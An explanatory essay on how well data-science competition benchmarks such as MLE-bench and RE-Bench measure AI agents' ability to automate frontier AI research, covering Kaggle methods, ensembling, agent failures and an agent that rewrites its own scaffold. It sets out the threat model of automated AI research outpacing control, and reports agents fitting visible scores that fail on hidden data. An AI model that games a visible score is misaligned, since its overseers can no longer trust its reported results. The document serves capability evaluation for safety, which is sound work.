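# What skill at data-science competitions captures and misses about frontier AI research work

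## What is a data-science competition, and why are AI agents tested on them?

A data-science competition is a contest in building predictive models. An organisation with a prediction problem publishes a dataset and a formula for scoring predictions. Teams spend weeks or months trying to get the best score, and the top teams win prize money, medals or both. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) defines the format more generally as a task that independent teams attempt in parallel within a fixed period, with an objective function for ranking their solutions.

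Most of those authors work at Kaggle, the largest platform for such contests. Anthony Goldbloom and Ben Hamner founded it in 2010, and Google bought it in 2017 (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025, *Kaggle Chronicles*). Kaggle had over 18 million users in May 2024, according to *Upskill your org in ML/AI with Kaggle* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, 2024), a Google guide for prospective contest hosts.

AI agents now attempt these contests too. An agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps. It writes code, runs it, reads the output and tries again. A program around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools and guides the steps. Researchers usually run agents on archived contests, long after they ended, and work out which medals the agents would have won. Much of the interest in the results comes from wanting to know whether AI systems can do, or will soon do, the research that advances frontier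 AI. How much we can learn about that from a medal depends on what entrants have to do, which is easiest to see by following one contest from start to finish.

### One contest from start to finish

In the summer of 2020, the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine and the International Skin Imaging Collaboration ran a Kaggle contest on recognising melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of skin lesions.

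The hosts' work began well before the contest opened. Dermatologists usually judge a mole by comparing it with the patient's other moles and looking for the odd one out, the "ugly duckling". Earlier image collections did not show which pictures came from the same person, so Rotemberg, Kurtansky and colleagues built one that did, described in *A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas* (2021). It holds 33,126 labelled images from 2,056 patients, including 584 images of melanomas confirmed by tissue examination. Two expert reviewers spent 22 hours looking for wrong labels, and the team removed 2.7% of the images checked.

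Competitors then received a description of the task and two sets of files. The training data were the 33,126 images, each with its label (benign or malignant) and facts about the patient, such as age and sex. The test data were 10,982 other images without labels, some of them from a hospital in Athens that had contributed nothing to the training data. An entry, or submission, was a table with one row per test image, which gave the image's identifier and the probability that the lesion was malignant.

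The host also fixes the metric, the formula that turns a submission into a score. Fewer than 2% of the training images here are malignant, so a model that called every lesion benign would be more than 98% accurate but useless. Because of this imbalance, as *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) notes, the contest used the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the submission gave a randomly chosen malignant image a higher number than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1.

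A first entry is easy to make. Doerschuk-Tiberi's sample entry for a practice contest on predicting the age of crabs takes about a dozen lines of code. It loads the training table, drops a non-numeric column, fits a standard model, predicts ages for the test rows, and saves the file. Competitors then spend weeks improving on their first entry.

During those weeks, competitors can see a public leaderboard that ranks them on part of the test data. The platform also scores every submission on the rest of the test data, but it hides those scores until the deadline, when it reveals the private leaderboard that determines the winners. The host limits how many submissions a team can make each day and how many it can enter in the final ranking. Without these limits, a team could submit thousands of variants and keep whichever one happened to fit the test data.

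The public score in the melanoma contest was nearly useless. The winners, Ha, Liu and Liu (2020), report in *Identifying Melanoma Images using EfficientNet Ensemble* that the public portion of the test data was about a tenth the size of the training set. If melanomas were as rare there as in the training data, it had fewer than 60 malignant images, so a few lucky or unlucky predictions could change a team's rank a lot. The winners ignored the public leaderboard and judged their models on validation data, labelled images they had kept out of training. Their final entry scored 0.9490 on the private leaderboard.

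Teams that do follow the public ranking can fall in the private one. In the M5 contest to forecast Walmart's sales, many top teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 because this raised their public score. They assumed that sales would rise in June, as in earlier years, but in June 2016 sales did not rise. Bönisch and Losaria describe teams from the public top 100 falling sharply while more cautious teams climbed between 1,000 and 5,000 places. Such large reversals seem to be rare. Sculley and colleagues cite earlier research that found public rank predicted private rank remarkably well across Kaggle contests.

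A team's medal depends on its private ranking and the number of teams in the contest. In a contest with 1,000 or more teams, the top 10% earn at least bronze, the top 5% earn at least silver, and gold goes to the first ten places plus 0.2% of the field. The melanoma contest drew 3,308 teams, according to *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), so gold went down to about 16th place, silver to about 165th and bronze to about 330th. In contests with fewer than 250 teams, the top 40% earn at least bronze. Because medals depend on rank, a score that wins gold against one group of teams could win nothing against a stronger group.

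### How MLE-bench turns contests into a test for agents

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, from OpenAI. It consists of 75 finished Kaggle contests that the researchers picked by hand. Each comes with its description, the data, a program that computes the metric, and a copy of the private leaderboard. The subjects range from sorting images and text to deciphering a carbonised ancient scroll, and the original prizes add up to almost two million dollars. The researchers judged 22 of the contests, including the melanoma contest, to be of low complexity, meaning that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting the time a model takes to train.

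An agent gets 24 hours per contest, while human entrants often had weeks or months. It works on a machine with one Nvidia A10 GPU, a processor suited to training neural networks. The agent reads the description, writes and runs code, and must save a submission file in the right place before time runs out. It can use a tool to check whether the file is valid, but the tool returns no score, so the agent has no public leaderboard to guide or mislead it. Its predictions must come from a model it has built, not from the language model's own knowledge, and it may not look up other people's solutions. Software compares its code with published notebooks to catch copying.

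A program then immediately scores the file and looks up where that score would have placed on the human leaderboard. The agent gets any medal that place would have earned. The headline figure, the medal rate, is the share of attempts that earn a medal of any colour. Chan and colleagues note that a perfect medal rate would be exceptional, since only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle contests.

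The comparison with humans is approximate. Kaggle often keeps the test labels secret after a contest ends, so for those contests Chan and colleagues made a new test set from part of the training data. For melanoma they set aside two of the sixteen files of labelled images, roughly 4,100 pictures. The agent therefore has fewer images to learn from than the 2020 entrants had, and its test has none of the Athens photographs, which were included to check whether a model still works on patients from an unfamiliar hospital. Chan and colleagues checked that sample submissions score similarly on the old and new test sets, which gives some reassurance about the average contest but less about any single one. Agents also have newer tools than many of the people they are ranked against.

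When Chan and colleagues announced the benchmark on October 10, 2024, the best performer was o1-preview, then a new OpenAI model, running in a scaffold called AIDE. It won a medal in 16.9% of attempts. Medal rates have since risen far above that.

The launch results show how much the scaffold matters. AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle contests, prompts the model for complete solutions, branches out from earlier ones and keeps trying to improve the score until time runs out. The older model GPT-4o had a medal rate of 8.7% with AIDE, but only 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose scaffolds, where runs often stopped early, sometimes within minutes. Repeated attempts also helped. The medal rate for o1-preview rose from 16.9% with one attempt at each contest to 34.1% when it had eight attempts and needed a medal in only one of them.

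With old contests, the language model may also have read the winning solutions in its training data. Chan and colleagues measured how familiar GPT-4o was with each contest's web pages and found no link with its performance. They also rewrote all 75 contest descriptions to make them hard to recognise, and the medal rate barely changed (8.4%, against 8.5% with the original descriptions). This is decent evidence that GPT-4o's results didn't depend on having seen the contests before, but they note that the finding may not hold for later models. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they tested knew the contents of Kaggle's standard test datasets in detail.

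### Why OpenAI built it

Chan and colleagues wanted to understand the risk that automated engineers will speed up AI research and development. They worry that agents able to do open-ended machine-learning research, including improving their own training code, could advance frontier models much faster than human researchers do. If models improve faster than anyone can understand the effects, developers may build models capable of catastrophic harm before they have adequate ways to secure and control them. Chan and colleagues also see benefits, such as faster work in medicine, climate science and AI safety.

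By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a safety policy that treats some form of this ability as something to watch for. The paper offers MLE-bench as a measure for all three policies. The policies are concerned with AI research automation, which means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers with little or no human help. That work has more parts than a competition does.

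### The stages of a research project

Suppose a team at an AI company suspects that repeated passages in its training text are making its language models worse. To find out, the team has to do roughly six things, though seldom in a neat sequence:

1. Choose a question. The team could study a hundred other things with the same people and computers, and has to decide that repetition is worth the time.
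2. Decide what would count as an answer. "Worse" might mean worse at predicting new text, worse at reasoning or more prone to recite, and a model can improve on one of these while slipping on another.
3. Devise a method. Someone has to define a repeated passage, find a way to detect it and plan a fair comparison.
4. Implement and run it. This means writing the code, starting the training runs, fixing what breaks and tuning the settings.
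5. Interpret the result. A gain might come from removing the repetition, from some side effect of the filter, or from chance.
6. Decide what to do next, whether that is to repeat the test on a larger model, drop the idea or pursue something odd that turned up along the way.

Research engineering is the work of implementing, running, debugging and tuning experiments whose purpose is already decided. Research taste is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them.

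### Two readings of a medal

One argument for treating medals as an early indicator of research automation is that winning one takes skills that AI research also requires. Given a page of text and a folder of files, an agent must train, without help, a model that beats most human entrants. To do so, it has to prepare large datasets, keep long training runs going and work out why a model performs badly. Chan and colleagues count all three among the core competencies of AI research and development, and they chose the contests to reflect the daily work of engineers at frontier companies. An idea for training a better model is of little use until someone tests it, so an agent that can run experiments removes a real constraint even if people still supply every idea. Automatic scoring makes the agent more useful because people can run many attempts and keep the best, as Chan and colleagues point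 out in slides for a 2025 conference talk.

An early indicator can cover just part of research, as long as it rises before the other research skills do, while there is still time to act on it. Chan and colleagues go further and suggest that a model that solves a large fraction of MLE-bench can probably also do many open-ended machine-learning tasks.

People who think medals measure a narrower skill point to the work done before the melanoma contest opened. The hosts had already chosen the question, defined success, and collected and checked the images. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their benchmark. They write that real AI research "often may not even have a clear problem statement", and that working out the data and the metric is part of the job. Adding more contests would not solve this, because a program can score a task only after someone has chosen the question and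 the measure. If the hard part of research is mainly making those choices and interpreting unexpected results, then an agent could win a medal in all 75 contests and still be unable to do research.

On this reading, the medals would reflect skill at improving a score on a fixed dataset, mostly by known methods. The launch results fit this, since agents did well where familiar approaches were enough and struggled to recover from their own mistakes. A scaffold designed for Kaggle multiplied one model's medal rate, and according to the 2025 slides, agents were not yet solving the hardest contests, which call for novel research. Working for a day on one GPU is also very different from training a frontier language model, and Chan and colleagues ask for tests closer to the work of people who train such models.

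If medals are an early indicator of research skill, agents that win them often should soon do well on research questions that have no metric attached. If medals instead measure a craft, the medal rate can approach its ceiling while performance on those questions stays low.

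## What does it take to win a competition?

Winners often publish their methods, so there is a good record of how they work. One of the clearest accounts is *The Kaggle Grandmasters Playbook*, by a team at NVIDIA who hold Kaggle's top rank, grandmaster. It covers tabular data, which is arranged in a table with one row per case and one column per fact. The team recommends GPUs for speed, which NVIDIA sells, but the techniques are standard among competitors.

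In an April 2025 contest, for example, entrants had to predict how many minutes of a podcast episode a listener would hear, using ten columns of data that included the episode's length. Chris Deotte of the NVIDIA team won and explained his solution in *Grandmaster Pro Tip*.

### The working method

Competitors start by finding a way to score their own models, since they will base almost every later decision on that score. They usually use k-fold cross-validation. They divide the training rows into, say, five parts, called folds, then train a model on four folds and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until each fold has served once as the validation set, and average the five scores.

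The split has to reproduce the difference between the training and test data. In the melanoma contest, for example, all of a patient's pictures should go into the same fold. Otherwise a model can do well by recognising a patient's skin, and the validation score will overstate how well it does on new patients. If the task is to forecast sales, the model should train on earlier months and predict later ones. The NVIDIA team also checks whether the test rows look different from the training rows, because a model can validate well and still fail on different data.

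The team then builds baselines, which are quick first models that later attempts have to beat. It builds several kinds at once, such as linear models, small neural networks and gradient-boosted trees (long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it). Comparing them shows early which kinds of model suit the data. Sometimes the baselines are nearly all a team needs. In a contest on predicting rainfall, the NVIDIA team came second by combining baseline models without improving the input data.

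Usually, though, the big gains on tabular data come from feature engineering, which means computing new input variables from the raw data to improve a model's predictions. A simple method is to join two columns. If a shop records region and day of the week, the combination "north, Sunday" may predict sales better than either column does alone. One contest had eight such columns, so pairing them gave 28 new variables. The team credits two of its first-place finishes to generating thousands of new variables and testing which ones helped.

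In the podcast contest, the most useful observation was that listening time, the quantity to be predicted, was roughly 0.72 times the episode length. The other nine columns changed it only slightly. So Deotte trained some models to predict listening time directly, some to predict its ratio to episode length, and some to predict how far each listener departed from the straight-line rule. Episode length was missing in 12% of the rows, so he trained another model to fill it in from the other columns.

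By this stage a competitor has dozens or hundreds of models, which differ in their algorithms, settings, input variables and targets. Ensembling combines several models' predictions into a single prediction. A simple method is hill climbing. You start with the best single model, try mixing in each of the others at various weights, keep whichever mixture most improves the validation score, and repeat until no addition improves it.

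Stacking goes further by training a new model on the predictions of the old ones. The new model can learn, for instance, to give more weight to one model for long episodes and to another for short ones. It has to be trained on predictions that each old model made for rows outside its own training folds, because a model's predictions for rows it was trained on are unrealistically good, and the new model would rely on them too much. Deotte ran 500 experiments, kept 75 models, and fed their predictions to a second level of models. The third level was a weighted average of the second level's predictions. The root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 11.44 minutes on the private leaderboard, compared with 11.54 in his own validation.

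A few final steps can raise the score slightly. Competitors often train the same model many times from different random starting points and average the predictions. They retrain their chosen models on all the training data, including the rows they had kept for validation. They may also use their best model to label the test rows, then add those rows to the training data and train again, a technique called pseudo-labelling.

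### Why combining models helps

Ensembling works because the errors of different models partly cancel out. Suppose a team has M models whose errors average zero, and the errors of each have the same variance s², a measure of how widely they scatter. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two models. If r is 1, the models always make the same mistakes, and if r is 0, their mistakes are unrelated. To get the variance of the average prediction's error, we add up the M variances, each s², and the M(M − 1) covariances, each rs², and divide the total by M². This simplifies to

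s²(r + (1 − r)/M).

Only the term with M in it shrinks as the team adds models. The rest comes from mistakes the models share, which averaging can't remove. With s² = 1 and ten models, the error variance is 0.82 if r is 0.8, but 0.55 if r is 0.5. Going from 10 to 150 models at r = 0.8 only lowers it to 0.80, while just two models at r = 0.5 bring it to 0.75.

Competitors therefore work hard to make their models different from each other, and they save the predictions of failed experiments. A mediocre model with unusual mistakes can improve an ensemble more than another copy of the best model. Unlike in the formula, models in real ensembles vary in quality and stacking doesn't weight them equally, but the same trade-off applies.

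A competitor who placed 369th among 4,143 teams in a March 2026 contest ran into this problem. In *Topological Depth vs. Pipeline Breadth (369/4143)*, he describes replacing a three-level stack on simple data with a two-level stack on much richer data. His private score fell from 0.9159 to 0.9145, which he blames on the new variables leading his models to make the same mistakes. He also halved the number of folds and removed a level of the stack, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but his explanation is what the formula would predict.

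### How choosing the best score misleads

Finally, the team has to decide which submissions to enter in the final ranking. The highest score so far is an imperfect guide because a high score is partly luck, and the more submissions a team compares, the luckier the best one is likely to be.

Suppose the public leaderboard uses 1,000 test rows, and a model is right 80% of the time in the long run. Its score on those rows will vary around 80% with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If a team submits 100 equally good models with independent errors, their scores will be like 100 independent draws from a bell curve, and the highest will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above the mean. The best submission would therefore score about 83%, three points above the models' long-run accuracy, even though it is no better than the others.

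Real submissions are correlated, which shrinks the effect. Most of a team's entries are variations on its earlier ones, so they get mostly the same rows right and wrong. If the public rows happen to be easy, all the scores rise together and their order stays the same. With a correlation of 0.9 between the scores, the best of 100 would look about one point too good instead of three. A larger test set would also help, because 10,000 rows would cut the standard error to 0.4 points.

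The inflated score matters only when the models differ in quality and luck makes a team pick a worse one. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on detecting the Higgs boson in which the team at the top of the public leaderboard finished eighth. The team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. Kaggle makes this kind of tuning harder by capping submissions and, as Blum and Hardt note in *The Ladder* (2015), by restricting to some extent how many digits of the score teams see.

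In practice, overfitting to the public rows seems to do little damage in most contests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. The two scores mostly rose together, even in a contest with about 35,000 submissions, whereas with overfitting, public scores would have kept rising while private scores stalled. Among the top 10% of submissions, the gaps between the scores were sometimes larger, but typically no more than about one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the contests with big gaps had tiny test sets (one had 90 public rows) or public and private rows that differed systematically. Bönisch and Losaria likewise find that public and private scores generally move in parallel.

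However, a small difference in score can mean a large difference in rank. Roelofs and colleagues point out that when many teams have nearly the same score, sampling noise can reshuffle them even if nobody has overfitted. In the Higgs contest, a later statistical check showed that first place was secure but that second and third could easily have swapped.

AI agents have more trouble with selection. On MLE-bench they have no public leaderboard, so they use their own validation scores to choose which solution to submit. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) tracked AIDE, the Kaggle-oriented scaffold from the benchmark's launch, over 24 hours on each of MLE-bench's 22 low-complexity contests. AIDE's medal rate kept rising when judged by its validation scores, but on the test data it levelled off and then fell slightly.

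To measure how many medals agents lost by choosing the wrong final submission, the researchers let each agent search for solutions as usual, then picked its final submission by test score, which is help that no real competitor gets. Every agent's medal rate rose by at least nine percentage points, from a starting rate of about 47% for the best agent. The agents had already written solutions good enough for those extra medals but had failed to select them. For the two agents with the most elaborate search methods, picking the right final submission helped as much as letting the agent see test scores throughout the search.

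These results don't contradict the 2019 findings. Roelofs and colleagues measured gaps in score, while Toledo and colleagues measured medals, and an entry can lose a medal through an error well under one point when the scores are close. An agent can also compare as many candidates as it has time to train, with no daily limit. The agents ran on models from early 2025 or before, mainly DeepSeek R1, and newer models may choose better. Some scaffolds now include safeguards. According to *ScienceFlow* (2026), the agent MLE-STAR checks its code for data leakage, where information about the answers slips into training and makes validation scores too good. Researchers have much the same difficulty choosing between candidates when their experiments are noisy.

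### A win with three language models

In March 2026 Deotte won another contest, this time with language models writing the code. The task, part of Kaggle's playground series, was to predict which customers of a telephone company would leave, and the metric was AUC, as in the melanoma contest. The richer data had backfired for the competitor in 369th place in this same telephone contest.

Deotte describes the win in NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* (2026). He used GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as agents, which together generated over 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments.

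Deotte directed the work and had the agents follow the team's four-step playbook of exploring the data, building baselines, engineering features and combining the models. His example instructions are quite specific. In one, he asks for a complete program that trains a particular kind of boosted-tree model with k-fold validation, prints the score for each fold and saves the predictions to disk. He explains that a person using a chat window has to run the code and paste the results back, whereas a tool such as Claude Code lets the model run the code itself.

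Ideas for new experiments could come from a person or from the models. Deotte recommends asking the models to read research papers and forum posts, to look for patterns in the data, or to brainstorm with a person. He doesn't say how many of the ideas that mattered came from the models, so it is hard to judge how much of the win to credit to them.

The final entry combined 150 of the 850 models in a four-level stack. The lowest level extracted features from the data, the middle two looked for patterns in the results, and the top level made the prediction. Deotte suggests having the agents try several ways to combine models, including hill climbing and stacking with regression, neural networks or boosted trees. He also recommends training a single new model to imitate the predictions of all the others, which can then join the ensemble.

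In the podcast contest eleven months earlier, Deotte ran 500 experiments, kept 75 models and stacked them in three levels. His account of that win mentions no agents. With agents, he ran 850 experiments, kept 150 models and stacked them in four levels, using nearly the same method on a larger scale. In the NVIDIA post, he says the slow parts used to be writing code for experiments and running it. He says GPUs had largely solved the second problem, and language models now write the code.

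A single win doesn't show much more than that. Deotte had won earlier contests without mentioning agents, so he might have won this one alone, and he was writing for a company that benefits when people run hundreds of experiments on GPUs. Still, running more experiments plausibly helps. Agents working without a human also do better with a better setup. When Toledo and colleagues ran AIDE with o1-preview in their own software environment, on a much faster GPU than the original tests used, its medal rate on the 22 contests was 45.9%, up from the 35.2% that OpenAI had measured.

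### A fixed recipe that placed 23rd

Six years before Deotte's agents, a program with no language model in it was already placing near the top of some tabular contests. It was AutoGluon-Tabular, from Amazon, which Erickson, Mueller and colleagues (2020) present in *AutoGluon-Tabular*. The user supplies a table and names the column to predict, which takes three lines of code. The program does the rest by a recipe that barely changes from one dataset to the next:

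1. It works out from the values whether each column holds numbers, categories, text or dates, and converts them into a form that models can use.
2. It trains a short list of standard models in a set order, including boosted trees, random forests and a neural network. It uses default settings and, in these tests, made no attempt to search for better ones.
3. It trains several copies of each model, leaving out a different part of the data each time, so that every row gets a prediction from a copy that hasn't seen it.
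4. It trains the same kinds of model again on those predictions together with the original columns, and takes a weighted combination of the results.

In a product-classification contest run by the retailer Otto, AutoGluon's score after four hours of training would have ranked 42nd out of 3,505 teams, and its score after 24 hours would have ranked 23rd. In a contest run by the bank BNP Paribas, its score after four hours would have ranked 39th out of 2,920. All three places would earn silver under the medal rules for contests of this size.

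These were AutoGluon's best results. Across the seven contests that it and all five rival systems completed, it beat about 70% of the human teams on average, which is well short of bronze in a large contest.

Most of its strength came from ensembling. Erickson and colleagues removed parts of the program one after another and measured the error on 39 other datasets, on a scale from 0 for the best version to 1 for the worst. The complete program averaged 0.17. The average rose to 0.22 without repeated rounds of the copying in step 3, and to 0.52 when they also removed the extra layer of stacking.

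AutoGluon also benefited from coming later. The Otto winners had published their solution by 2016, and two of the boosted-tree programs that AutoGluon relies on come from papers published in 2017 and 2018. More importantly, AutoGluon reached 23rd place partly by stacking models in several layers, a technique that had already won first place in the same contest. Erickson and colleagues name the Otto winners among the people who had shown that this technique wins contests, and they describe AutoGluon as a collection of best practices that Kaggle competitors already understood well.

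### What a high rank tells us about research ability

AutoGluon outranked 99% of the teams in the Otto contest without using the contest's description. It has no information about whether it is predicting insurance claims or product categories, and it can't form a hypothesis or work out that people listen to about 72% of a podcast.

A high rank is good evidence of research ability only if a competitor without that ability would be unlikely to get one. This isn't always true in tabular contests, where an agent can win a medal either by investigating the problem or by stacking many standard models, and we can't tell which it did from the rank alone. An agent that wins with AutoGluon's recipe has shown that it can write working code and manage a long series of experiments, which is useful but much less than research.

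Competitions can still require insight. Deotte's observation about the podcast data is a small piece of analysis, and it takes judgement to build a validation split that matches the test data. Contests have also helped spread new methods, such as the boosted-tree program XGBoost, which became popular after the Higgs contest. Moving from 23rd place to first may take a lot of insight, too. A fixed recipe can reach a high rank in some contests, but that doesn't show that everyone with a high rank used one.

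Tabular contests are also probably the easiest kind to automate, so the same approach may not work for other contests. Every table arrives in roughly the same form, a handful of model types works well on most of them, and the models often train quickly enough for a competitor to try hundreds. The medical images, bird recordings and carbonised scroll in MLE-bench have much less in common, and AutoGluon-Tabular can't be used for most of those contests. *MLZero* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2025) states that conventional automatic machine learning systems often struggle with varied kinds of data and need experts to set them up by hand.

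Fang and colleagues, who also work at Amazon, used language models to fill that gap. In their system, MLZero, agents inspect the files, identify the task, pick a software library, write code that uses it and fix the errors. MLZero won six gold medals and two silver on 21 of the easier MLE-bench contests, with three hours for each. They add that the libraries they had connected to it could not handle many of the contests.

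So a medal in an image or audio contest shows more flexibility than one in a contest on tabular data, but it needn't involve a new idea. The winners of the melanoma contest combined models from EfficientNet, an existing family of image-recognition networks, and an agent that knows the published solutions to similar problems can do the same. To find out whether an agent followed a known method or devised its own, we would have to read its code and experiment log.

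## What does competition skill share with research engineering?

Whatever method an agent chooses, it needs code that reads the data, trains a model without crashing and finishes before the deadline. Engineers at AI companies need to write such code too, so this is the part of research skill that medals are most likely to reflect.

### The loop common to both

Suppose two people are starting work. One is entering the melanoma contest. The other works for an AI company and has to run a colleague's planned experiment on repeated passages in training text.

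Both kinds of work start with reading. A competitor classifying medical images should notice that many of them come from the same patient, which affects how to split them into training and validation sets. An engineer testing whether removing repeated passages improves a language model should notice that this also shortens the training text, so a fair comparison needs two models trained on the same amount of text.

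The next step is to write the training pipeline, a program that loads data in small batches, runs each batch through the model, measures the error, adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to reduce that error, and periodically saves a copy of the model. The first version usually fails. If the GPU runs out of memory, smaller batches may fix it. If the error shoots up towards infinity, the program is probably adjusting the parameters too much at each step. Some faults don't stop the program and produce no symptom except a poor score. When a melanoma model's validation AUC stays near 0.5, for example, the code may be pairing images with the wrong labels.

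Both people also have to budget computing time. Suppose one pass through the melanoma images takes 50 minutes on an agent's GPU. Five folds with ten passes each would take 2,500 minutes, or nearly 42 hours, but MLE-bench gives the agent only 24 hours. The agent can shrink the images or make fewer passes, but it has to time one pass first to know that it needs to. The engineer does the same calculation for a reserved block of the company's machines.

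MLE-bench covers this loop fairly well, including the large mixed datasets, long training runs and weak models its designers had in mind. Besides the 22 low-complexity contests, Chan and colleagues picked 38 that they thought would take an experienced engineer two to ten hours to solve sensibly, and 15 that would take longer, again leaving out training time. Agents also start from scratch. In an earlier benchmark, MLAgentBench, they were given a simple working solution to improve by 10%, which spared them much of the work of building a pipeline.

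### How the agents of 2024 failed

When MLE-bench launched, agents often failed at the basic task of submitting a valid file. GPT-4o, running in AIDE, submitted a file in 70.7% of its attempts, but a valid one in only 54.9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet submitted a valid file in 51.1% of attempts and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 27.3%. Even o1-preview failed to submit a valid file about one time in six. The agents could check their files with a validation tool as often as they liked, and their prompts encouraged it, but they didn't always do so.

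Failures to produce a valid file account for a good part of the difference between models. Over all attempts, o1-preview's medal rate was nearly double GPT-4o's. Among attempts that produced a valid file, the rates were about 20% for o1-preview and 16% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's valid files probably came mostly from easier contests, which would raise its rate in this second comparison, but reliability clearly mattered a lot.

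Agents also managed computing resources poorly. Chan and colleagues found that agents ran commands that overloaded the disk or memory, which killed the process and ended the run. The agents rarely mentioned how long their code would take to run. One general-purpose scaffold, MLAB, kept opening files thousands of lines long until they filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

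GPT-4o made almost no use of better hardware. Its medal rate was 8.7% with the standard GPU, 9.1% with no GPU and 10.2% with two, and the margins of error are wide enough that the true rates could all be the same. In the two-GPU logs that the researchers read, GPT-4o never tried to use the second GPU. Its medal rate rose to 11.8% when it had 100 hours per contest instead of 24 and room for ten times as many candidate solutions.

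### Which faults remain in 2026

Better scaffolds can address some of these faults. The easiest to fix is the model stopping too early, because the scaffold can keep prompting it for improvements, as AIDE did in 2024.

The problem of overfilled context has lasted longer. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from Weco AI, the company behind AIDE, reports tests of a simplified AIDE that put the full history of earlier attempts into many of its prompts, so the prompts grew during each run. On one benchmark, 48 runs ended early because of the context limit. Developers are still working on the problem for long coding sessions too. In its September 2026 launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a new way for its coding agent, Codex, to keep and retrieve earlier work when the context window fills.

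Agents can still manage their time badly. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses biology tests in which Anthropic's 2026 model over-engineered its work, checked itself unproductively and sat idle for eight hours of a 24-hour study. He argues, probably rightly, that a competent user would have stepped in. But an agent that needs this supervision is a weaker substitute for an engineer than its best work suggests.

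Agents also still write code that crashes, but this does less harm now because a scaffold can catch the error and prompt the agent to fix it. The remaining faults matter most in long unsupervised runs, where agents would need to be dependable to fully automate research.

### RE-Bench

RE-Bench, short for Research Engineering Benchmark, compares agents with people on work closer to that of an AI company. Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024), from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, wrote seven tasks for it:

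- Speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on new data) without changing the result.
- Write a faster GPU kernel, a low-level program that carries out one operation on the chip.
- Repair a language model after someone has scrambled part of it.
- Predict the best settings for a training run much larger than any the entrant may try.
- Build a language model without using division or exponentials.
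- Train the small model GPT-2 to answer questions, using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good outputs.
- Write a scaffold that helps an older model solve programming problems in the language Rust.

A program scores each result on a scale where 0 is the starting solution supplied with the task and 1 is a strong solution by the benchmark's designers. For a human comparison, METR had 61 experts make a total of 71 eight-hour attempts in the same environments as the agents.

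With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours in total, which either side could divide among several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, and one wrote a faster kernel than any expert did, but they gained less from extra time. GPT-4o also improved only a little when given 100 hours on MLE-bench.

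The models in that comparison included o1-preview, which won medals in about 17% of its MLE-bench attempts around the same time. So a model could miss a medal in most attempts and still beat experts at short engineering tasks. The two benchmarks measure overlapping skills, but a medal rate doesn't convert directly into a number of expert hours.

These results are now two years old, and developers have since built RE-Bench into their safety testing. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a survey by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, lists it as the test behind one developer's classification of "ML R&D uplift", a category in Google DeepMind's safety framework. Machine-learning research remained one of the four main risk domains in the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Newer models outperform people on similar but longer tasks, so the eight-hour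 crossover no longer describes the best systems.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

RE-Bench and MLE-bench each measure a model's skill at one point in time. Weco's experiment tests whether improvements an agent makes on one set of engineering tasks carry over to others.

The system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent tries to improve code for a set of tasks. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the first agent's results and its scaffold (the code around its language model), rewrites the scaffold, and tests the new version. If the new version beats the best so far, it becomes the one to rewrite next. The language models stay the same, with Gemini 3 Flash in the inner loop and Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer. Every version gets the same dollar budget for each task, so none can win by spending more.

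Srikanth and colleagues selected the rewrites on three kinds of task:

- machine-learning engineering, where the agent trains a model to do well on a metric
- heuristic algorithm engineering, which resembles programming contests in which entrants look for good solutions to scheduling or packing problems
- harness engineering, where the agent improves the prompts and control code of another AI agent

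The inner agent can see one score while it works, but the outer loop evaluates it on hidden data. This precaution was sensible, because in three runs of the experiment, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best version on the visible score. A Kaggle team that trusts the public leaderboard can likewise choose a model that does worse on hidden data.

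Over eight days, the main run tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The average hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while the scaffold that Weco's staff had spent two years developing scored 0.749. Two other runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The team then tested the original scaffold and two of its successors on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection.

| Benchmark and measure | Original | After step 47 | After step 85 | Weco's human-built agent |
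|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: contest performance in algorithm engineering | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-bench: mean percentile on 22 contests | 67.8 | 73.0 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| FML-bench: mean improvement on research code, % | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2: gain in forecast skill | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

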